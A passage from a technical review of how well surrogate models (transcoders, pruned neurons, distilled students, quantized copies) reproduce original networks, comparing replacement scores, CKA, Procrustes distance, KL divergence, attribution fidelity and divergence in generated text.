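*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both well above Anthropic's figures for the "telephone" prompt. But the transcoders explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so their reconstruction error was larger than the 11.5% for the largest transcoder of Anthropic's 18-layer model. The networks and prompts differ, so neither comparison shows which transcoder is better. A short prompt with an obvious answer can also score well, as 'The opposite of "large" is' did when it scored 0.77 on GPT-2.

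Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score during training. When they tried to optimise the replacement score directly, training became unstable and the results were noisy.

### Testing the response to a change

If the local replacement model works like the original, the same change to both should have the same effect. The Anthropic researchers altered the activations at one token position in each model, subtracted the activations from an unaltered run, and compared the differences at later layers. In one version, they altered features in an earlier layer, which they expected to produce the most realistic disturbances.

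One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. The lowest possible error at a cosine similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the changes were about the right size and most of the error was in their direction.

The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The direction got worse gradually, but the size could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization denominators cause the size errors, since the original network rescales its activations as they grow and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest models.

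Transcoders with more features did worse on this test, although they had better reconstruction and top-token agreement. The size of their responses was less accurate, and there were signs that the direction was slightly less accurate too. A researcher who chooses a transcoder by agreement rate could therefore pick one whose internal responses are less like the original's.

The test also misses errors that arise when a change would have redirected the original model's attention, because the researchers froze attention in both models.

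In another test, they switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original network. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the weights the researchers used to draw the graph. The test is therefore only informative about indirect effects.

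Such predictions can be specific, but they are not always right. For the addition problem "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph if the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

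### Pruned neurons as a surrogate

A much simpler way to make an MLP sparse is to keep its most active neurons and set the rest to zero. *Circuit Tracing* included this as a baseline, using a threshold to decide which neurons to keep. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than this baseline on every metric in the comparison.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a small correction changes the result. They first confirmed the earlier finding on Google's Gemma 3 4B, keeping about 50 of the most active neurons per token. Without correction, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average activation. When they trained a linear map to adjust the pruned MLP's output, KL fell below that of the transcoders, although FVU remained substantially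 higher. They also found the lower KL in other models.

A linear map can help this much if the missing neurons' contribution is partly predictable from the kept ones. If the kept neurons always supplied half of the full output, doubling their output would restore it exactly. The two papers therefore don't conflict, because Anthropic's result is about uncorrected neurons, which can score poorly even when they carry the important information.

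Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed replacement scores for attribution graphs built from neurons, using 30 prompts. The surrogates rank differently on each measure:

| Measure | Better surrogate |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Pruned neurons with the linear map |
| FVU | Transcoders |
| Replacement score, 10 to 100 active units per token | Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons, but TopK transcoders don't |
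| Match with the MLP's Jacobian, late layers | Pruned neurons without the map equal or beat a Gemma Scope transcoder |

Replacement scores are only comparable at the same number of active units, because keeping every neuron would leave no reconstruction error and give a perfect score of 1.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski added further terms to the correction, FVU improved but KL did not. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, since FVU also counts variance that later layers do not use.

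However, they trained the linear map on both FVU and KL, whereas transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen's short fine-tune on KL improved autoencoders, so it might also help transcoders. Until someone tunes both surrogates the same way, the KL result is better evidence that pruned neurons can work well than that they outperform transcoders.

The Jacobian result doesn't depend on the linear map, and it suggests why neurons perform so well. Many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely aligned input and output directions. In late layers, these copies account for about half of all feature activations across 13 open-source transcoders, and they provide most of the match with the MLP's Jacobian. The other features vary more between training runs and stay closer to their random starting values.

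The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random initialization. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### An agreement rate of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models extract facts from a conversation, update a stored memory and answer questions from it. For the smallest of four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, it reports that the replacement model matches the original on 98.7% of prompts. That seems far better than the 50% for Anthropic's replacement model.

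| Qwen-3 model | Agreement | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The evaluation used 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, or 150 per model, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 95.3% to 99.8%, so a difference of two matches between models means little.

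The prompts are also much more restricted than Anthropic's. Every prompt ends with fixed structured text, and the models only have to predict the next token. For the memory-updating task, the instructions allow four answers (add, update, delete or none). The original model may be very confident about many of these tokens, and Anthropic's filter would have removed any prompt where its confidence was 80% or higher.

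The error terms could matter even more. Mao and colleagues replaced each MLP with its own transcoder, and the local replacement model they describe for tracing circuits includes error terms and frozen attention. They don't say whether they included the error terms when they measured agreement. If they did, agreement should be 100% and KL divergence should be zero, apart from rounding.

The published KL values are close to what rounding alone can produce. Yang and colleagues compared two bfloat16 runs of one model and found that they differed by 0.0011 nats, and Mao and colleagues used the same number format. If the error terms were turned off, transcoders replaced at least 28 MLPs at once and changed the predictions about as little as rounding does. Easy prompts might explain some of that, but the result would be remarkable compared with Anthropic's 50%.

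In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found no sign of the internal circuits that larger models use to extract facts, and they cite the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But if the error terms were on, the figure can't rule that out, because even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match the original. Repeating the test on the same prompts with the error terms off would settle this.

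### Tracing an image generator

In an image generator, errors can compound over repeated passes through the network as well as over layers. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell] in a setup that starts from random noise and passes it through the same network four times. Each pass removes some of the noise, and its output is the input to the next. They traced circuits through transcoders for the first 16 of the network's 57 blocks, with separate transcoders for text and image activations.

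Their local replacement model also freezes attention and adds the reconstruction errors back in, so its output matches the original's by construction. Each graph explains only how strongly one feature activates at one position and step, not the whole image. For image features, earlier features in the pruned graph account for 46% of the input to be explained, error terms for 30%, and the prompt and noise for 12%. Pruning and thresholds account for the rest. For text features, earlier features account for 84%.

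Positive and negative contributions can cancel in these shares, so they are not comparable with replacement scores. The 30% also includes contributions from features whose inputs the researchers didn't trace, so it isn't all transcoder error.

The end-to-end tests changed features during generation and evaluated the finished image. Transcoders replaced only the MLPs containing the changed features, and the rest of the network ran unmodified. The tests therefore check whether the graphs identify features that affect the image, but not whether the network could still generate it with transcoders in many layers at once.

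In one test, text activations accounted for 89.9% of the influence on image features in the graphs at the first step, but only 5.4% at the last. Consistent with the graphs, suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps, but from none when done during the last two.

A stricter test concerned colours. The generator often ignores requests for unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, and produces the usual red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red, either alone or with three text features chosen in different ways. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 240 images per method:

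| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that often activate with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen using the graph produced the requested colour 5.4 points more often than features chosen by counting which ones activate together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that intervening on its features ruined fewer objects. These results are modest evidence for the graph. The interventions multiplied each feature's activation by −80, so they provide little evidence about whether the graph predicts the size of smaller, more realistic effects.

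## Similar internal representations and similar outputs

A transcoder's output has one number for each activation it imitates, so researchers can measure its error by subtraction. This doesn't work for a surrogate with its own layers, such as a distilled student. The student may have 512 neurons in a layer where the teacher has 768, and even if the widths match, the fifth neuron in one network has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. Representational similarity scores avoid this problem by measuring whether inputs with similar activations in the teacher also have similar activations in the student.

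### CKA, Procrustes distance and stitching

Let *X* be a table of the original network's activations at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* be the same table for the surrogate. Subtract the mean from every column. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is then

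$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is equivalent to taking the dot product between every pair of inputs in each network and computing the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as one of the most widely used scores of its kind.

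CKA stays the same when the activations are rotated or reflected, which includes any reordering of the neurons, or when they are all multiplied by the same number. It changes when some directions are stretched more than others, even though the next layer could undo that by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues chose this for two reasons. First, a score that stayed the same under every invertible linear transformation would give the same result for any two representations with at least as many independent neurons as test inputs. Second, the relative size of different directions is fairly consistent between training runs, so it seems to be a real property of what networks learn.

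Procrustes distance rotates one table of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to have a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use the other's activations. Researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a small learned map, usually linear, and measure how well the combined network performs. Splicing in an autoencoder is similar but has no learned map to correct mismatches. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA and finds that the two can give significantly different results. It also points out that a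 stitched network's performance has an intuitive meaning, while CKA values do not.

### A CKA of 0.99995 with the output lost

As with the fraction of variance unexplained, a surrogate can get a good CKA score after losing a low-variance direction that determines the answer. Suppose the original's activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, independent direction, and the output depends only on the second. For a surrogate that keeps only the first, CKA with the original is

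$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995$$

but it has lost everything that determines the output. Now consider another surrogate that keeps both directions exactly and adds a third, with a variance of 1,000, which the output ignores:

| Surrogate | CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | Share of the output a linear map can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the second direction | 0.99995 | 0.01 | None |
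| Keeps both and adds an unused one | 0.10 | 1.39 | All |

CKA and Procrustes distance both score the useless surrogate, which is missing a direction, as closer to the original network than the surrogate with an extra direction. Stitching would rank the two correctly, because a linear map can discard an extra direction but can't restore a missing one.

The first surrogate's fraction of variance unexplained is about 1%, roughly 200 times larger than the amount by which its CKA falls short of 1. CKA squares the variances, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts for only a ten-thousandth as much. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains in the same way why CKA depends more on high-variance directions than a version of Procrustes distance does. Noise can cause the opposite error, which the second row shows. *Discovering alternative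 solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

Some researchers also train students to match their teachers on CKA. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) defines 1 − CKA as a distance for this purpose and cites earlier uses with image and language models. In the example, a student that had learned only the first direction could improve its CKA by just 0.00005, so the CKA part of its training would do almost nothing to make it learn the second.

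### How the scores perform on real networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran a similar test on BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components (the independent directions in which activations vary) from its last-layer activations, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage, they trained a linear probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable once the reduced activations were further from the originals, by a given score, than the activations of a second BERT trained from a different random seed.

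| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% with nothing deleted, and guessing would give 50%. When deletions had lowered the accuracy to below 65%, the representation's CKA similarity to the original was still as high as a retrained network's.

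The third score is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in the two networks whose activations are most correlated. It detected the deletions earliest, but it rated layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Differences between random seeds therefore affected the score more than large differences in depth. CKA matched corresponding layers better than CCA did, and Procrustes distance was in between.

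A representation score can sometimes reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. All had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set of misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances between their activations on ordinary sentences correlated with differences in their accuracy on the misleading ones. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. But among models that also differed in their pretraining seeds, no score had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two stress tests, and on corrupted images the correlations were 0.06 or less.

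CKA can also report a large difference when the outputs are identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some inputs' activations move a long way in one direction and the rest stay still. If only one of *n* inputs moves, and its activations were originally of average size, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n-1}$$

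where *d* is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, one outlier can reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.001. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction of the move, the network's output doesn't change at all.

Davari and colleagues also deliberately altered the activations of trained networks. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could give several layers almost any CKA values they chose while hardly affecting the networks' behaviour. Outliers affect CKA in ordinary comparisons too. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

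Small test sets can also inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more neurons than inputs. If two layers of *p* neurons have independent random activations on *n* inputs, their expected score is about *p*/(*n* + *p*). With 768 neurons per layer, that is about 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. A debiased version of CKA corrects this and can take negative values.

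The broadest comparison of these scores is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs 24 similarity scores through six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests use ten networks that differ only in their random seed to check whether pairs with more similar activations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. Three check whether a score can distinguish groups of networks that were trained differently, such as networks that learned from random labels. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

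Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. No score did well everywhere. These are CKA's results in the three examples that Klabunde and colleagues single out:

| Test | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs | GraphSAGE, graph data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with output differences | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation with accuracy differences | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
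| Telling apart networks that rely on different shortcuts (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retrained networks tend to give similar outputs, and this narrow range of differences makes any correlation with representational similarity harder to find. Klabunde and colleagues used the last hidden layer for their output tests, where similarity might be expected to predict output differences well because the layer is only one step from the output. The result for shortcuts, which are artificial cues in the training data that reveal the label, is a bigger concern for surrogates because a useful surrogate should rely on the same cues as the original. CKA detected this reliance perfectly in two of the examples but poorly in BERT.

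### Nearly identical outputs from different representations

Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this for models that compute each answer's logit as the dot product of an embedding of the input and an "unembedding" of the answer. Most language models and classifiers work this way.

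If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, their embeddings must match up to an invertible linear transformation. (This assumes that the embeddings and unembeddings make use of every available dimension.) One might expect two models with nearly the same probabilities to have nearly matching embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, using the following construction:

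1. Give every answer an unembedding of the same length *ρ*, each pointing in a different direction. Each input's embedding points most nearly towards the unembedding of its top answer.
2. Build a second model by shuffling which answer has which unembedding.
3. Move each input's embedding along with its top answer, keeping the same angle between the two. If "cat" was next to "dog" in the first model, it might now be next to "truck".
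4. Increase *ρ* in both models. The embeddings stay where they are, but each model becomes more confident in its top answer.

The two models always have the same top answer, and as *ρ* grows, both give it a probability close to 1. They still disagree about the other answers, but those have so little probability that they barely affect KL.

Suppose one model gives an image probabilities of 0.998 for "cat", 0.0019 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence between them is 0.0053 nats. If both small probabilities shrink tenfold in each model, the KL divergence also falls about tenfold, even though the first model still gives "dog" 19 times the probability of "truck" and the second still does the reverse.

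Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models built this way:

| Length of the unembeddings (*ρ*) | KL (nats) | Mean canonical correlation of the embeddings | LLV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.317 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

The mean canonical correlation would be 1 if a linear transformation could turn one set of embeddings into the other, but it stays near zero while the KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude.

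This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often training produces such pairs. It is most relevant to surrogates that learn their own embeddings and unembeddings, such as a student trained from random weights. An autoencoder spliced into the original network has to use the original's unembeddings, so a shuffle like this would change the outputs. Mismatches are still possible in the middle of the network, where Braun and colleagues found that autoencoders trained only to match the original's output produced quite different activations.

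### A distance that does carry over

The last column of the table is the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance, which Nielsen and colleagues designed to detect this kind of difference. It uses only the models' output probabilities, but it compares them on a logarithmic scale and doesn't weight them by how likely each answer is. The main term for an answer *y* is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y|x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y|x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]}$$

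where *p* and *p′* are the two models' probabilities, and *ψ*<sub>p</sub>(*y*) is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log ratio between the probability of *y* and that of a fixed reference answer. The distance is the largest such term over the answers, together with similar terms that exchange the roles of inputs and answers. (Two further terms with a small weight make it a proper metric.) An answer with a probability of one in a million can therefore determine the score.

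If the LLV distance is at most *ε* and the embeddings have *M* dimensions, then the dissimilarity between the models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*Mε*. The dissimilarity score adjusts for linear transformations of the embeddings that don't affect the output. The theorem therefore limits how much the representations can differ using only the models' outputs, but the limit is informative only if *ε* is below 1/(2*M*). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0001 for 4,096, a typical width for a language model. Computing the distance also requires log-probabilities for all answers except one, so a stored list of the most likely tokens isn't enough. For now, the theorem is more useful for explaining what KL misses than for testing large surrogates.

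Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with embeddings of only two dimensions so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

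This example shows that networks with equal loss can have different representations, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem. The KL between the two networks was large, at about 1.1 nats, and their LLV distance of about 1.55 was well above the 0.25 threshold for the guarantee. Embedding ten classes in two dimensions is unusually restrictive, and the high loss suggests that it hurt the networks' performance.

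Larger networks may have less of this problem. On artificial data with between 4 and 18 classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had smaller LLV distances from each other and more similar embeddings. Even the widest networks had two-dimensional embeddings, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

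### Whether two models use the same evidence

Representation scores and output scores support different claims. Someone who probes a surrogate to find out what information the original encodes, or how it arranges that information, needs evidence that their activations match. A low KL doesn't provide this. Someone who uses a surrogate to predict the original's answers needs an output score, and a high CKA is no substitute. CKA can even mislead about encoded information if that information is in a low-variance direction, so it helps to also train probes on both models or stitch them together. (The two kinds of score can also rank surrogates differently, as when corrected neurons beat transcoders on KL but explained less variance.)

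Many explanations make a further claim, that the original gave its answer because of a particular part of the input. Chlenski and colleagues, who studied open language models as surrogates for closed ones, tested this separately. They compared models at three levels:

- Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds for the possible answers.
- Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the *changes* in log-odds when the researchers delete one sentence or word from the prompt. It measures whether the same parts of the prompt matter to both models.
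- Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the two models, including their attention patterns and how their final representations respond to the same deletions.

The study compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first two levels need only the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which some companies provide for their closed models. These probabilities aren't available for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so the study excluded them.

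On BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity over all pairs was 0.718, and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Across seven combinations of benchmark and deletion method, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between models. (For questions with more than two answers, Chlenski and colleagues used a multivariate version of the squared correlation.)

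That count makes the contrast look stronger than it is. As with Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, part of the pooled prediction fidelity comes from models favouring the same answer. Attributions are differences between log-odds on the same question, so this effect cancels out. Separating BoolQ questions by their true answer closes most of the gap between the two medians:

| BoolQ questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
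|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The order reverses in the last two rows, but selecting questions that both models answer correctly restricts the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The attribution score is better evidence on its own. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements on the same models, the squared correlation was at least 0.913, and when they shuffled the attributions, it was 0.175. The median of 0.451 is far from both, so the models share some reasons for their answers but differ on many.

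The internal comparisons help to explain the disagreement. For a question with two possible answers, the change in log-odds is a product of three quantities:

$$\Delta\ell=\|\Delta z\|\;\|v\|\;\cos(\Delta z,v)$$

Here Δ*z* is the change in the final representation and *v* is the direction that separates the two answers, which is fixed for each model. Two models can therefore react equally strongly to a deletion and still change their answers differently. Among the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues could examine internally, the medians on BoolQ were:

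| What they compared | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction) | 0.650 |
| Change in log-odds (attribution) | 0.399 |
| Size of the change in representation | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the change with the answer direction | 0.201 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |

Attention had the highest agreement of any signal, but it barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer (median squared correlation of 0.002). Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models reach an answer in the same way.

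A surrogate with imperfect attribution fidelity can still be useful on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and a simple overlap rule, such as picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, was right 63% of the time. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Choosing the prompts where the surrogate was most confident in its answer didn't improve the success rate for any of the 12 model pairs they tried.

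## From single tokens to generated text

Most of the language model scores described so far come from teacher forcing, where a changed decision affects only one position. In free generation, one changed token gives the two models different prefixes, and everything they write afterwards may differ, even if they would have made identical predictions from the same prefix.

### How soon two outputs separate

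Suppose both models use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Their outputs are identical only if no decision changes anywhere along the original's text. If each decision changes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that outputs of *n* tokens match is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Changed decisions per token | Identical outputs, 100 tokens | Identical outputs, 500 tokens | Median position of the first change |
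|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none | 14 |

An agreement rate of 99% therefore allows nearly all long outputs to differ.

Helcig and colleagues provide a real case with their compressed copy of Qwen3-8B, which changed 1.9% of the top tokens in the original's greedy answers to 15 prompts. Agreement ranged from 96.1% on a question about mRNA vaccines to 99.6% on a cookie recipe. But every answer contained at least one changed decision, so none of the 15 would have come out identical if the copy had written its own. (Up to the first change, both models have the same prefix, so teacher forcing finds the exact point at which greedy outputs separate, apart from rounding effects.)

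The changes were spread roughly evenly over the answers, so a longer prefix did not in itself make the copy less accurate. Helcig and colleagues take the even spread as confirmation that quantization errors don't compound over longer texts, but their test can't show this. Teacher forcing puts the copy back on the original's text after every token, so one changed word can't lead to another. They also describe all 124 changes as minor differences in wording, formatting or punctuation, but the copy never continued from any of them, so the test can't show whether larger differences would have followed.

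### Why changes are not independent

*Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B with a 4-bit one on 150 school maths problems. Under teacher forcing, 3.79% of next-token decisions changed. If the changes were independent, half of the 4-bit outputs would have matched the 8-bit ones for about 18 tokens. But when the 4-bit model wrote freely, the median index of the first different token was 2.

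An answer can begin in many equally good ways, which probably explains much of the gap. In one problem, after "We are told that a candle", the 8-bit model started some bold text and the 4-bit model wrote "melts". Most of the changes occurred where the 4-bit model was uncertain. The 15% of steps where its top two logits were closest contained 94% of the changed decisions.

Uneven rates can make identical outputs either rarer or more common than the formula predicts. Here are three cases with 100-token outputs and an average of 1% changed decisions:

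| Where decisions change | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Equally often at every position | 37% |
| 50% of the time at one position, 0.5% at each of the others | 30% |
| 2% of the time on half of the prompts, never on the rest | 57% |

The teacher-forced record of which positions changed in which outputs is therefore enough to predict how many outputs will match, but the average rate is not.

Length also predicts divergence less reliably than the formula implies. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that between 30% and 64% of greedy answers to GSM8K maths problems changed when only the numerical precision of the computation changed. If every answer had reached the 256-token limit and the changes were independent, a rate of 0.14% to 0.4% per token would have produced those figures. Longer answers to 50 harder problems did not diverge more often. The number of steps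 with a small margin mattered more than the length of the answer, and once one token differed, the outputs usually stayed different.

As with correctness flips, a fair baseline for exact match is how often the original model matches itself. Here, it did so on only 36% to 70% of outputs after a change of number format. Changing the inference software can have a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same model on different inference programs and found that outputs diverged much earlier on difficult benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

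### The KL divergence of a whole output

KL divergence extends from single tokens to whole outputs. Let *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) be the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give to a complete output *y*. Each is the product of the model's next-token probabilities, so the log ratio of the two products is a sum over tokens. Averaging over outputs sampled from the original gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_t \ln\frac{p(y_t|y_{<t})}{q(y_t|y_{<t})}\right]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot|y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

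where *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the text before token *t*. The second step holds that prefix fixed and averages over the next token, which is the definition of KL at one position. This result is called the chain rule.

Per-token divergences add up over a generated text. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so the surrogate typically gives the original's output about 1/150 of the probability that the original does (*e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148).

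The chain rule also requires the test text to be sampled from the original. Suppose the original begins its answer with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the surrogate is evenly split. Their next predictions are the same after "yes", but the KL between them is 1 nat after "no".

| Test text | KL at the first token | KL at the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the original | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
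| The original's greedy output | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Sampled from the surrogate | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Only the first total is the KL between the two models' whole outputs. Greedy text always begins with "yes" and misses the disagreement that follows "no". Text from the surrogate visits that disagreement five times as often as the original's own text does. (It would be the right text for the KL in the other direction, with the log ratios reversed as well.)

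Researchers often use other text for convenience. *DivMerge* (2025), which presents a method for merging several language models into one, sums the divergence over text generated greedily from the reference model, citing simplicity. This score is legitimate, but it covers only one of the original's possible outputs for each prompt.

A poor choice of text can badly distort the result. Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* describes a discarded set of reference texts, made by having chat models continue raw text greedily. The models fell into loops, and between 99% and 100% of the Gemma texts repeated more than half of their four-token sequences. On these texts, about a tenth as many decisions changed at a given KL.

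Text written by the surrogate can differ systematically from the original's. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a 3-bit copy after identical prefixes. The average KL was highest where the copy chose words that reopen a line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens. The copy wrote more of the high-KL words than of the low-KL ones, reversing the usual balance. A test on the original's text would therefore underestimate how often the copy, when writing freely, reaches the kinds of position where the two models disagree.

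### Training students on their own outputs

The same mismatch causes a problem in distillation called exposure bias. A student trained only on text written by its teacher or by people learns to continue only from good prefixes. When it generates text itself, the prefix contains its own mistakes, which it was not trained to continue from. A student can therefore score well under teacher forcing and still drift away from the teacher over a long answer.

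Generalized knowledge distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the student write some of the training text itself. The teacher then supplies its probabilities for every next token in that text, including after a mistake. As Ramesh and colleagues describe it, the training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed text}}[D]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}[D]$$

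where *D* is a divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions and λ is the weight on the student's own text, 0.5 by default.

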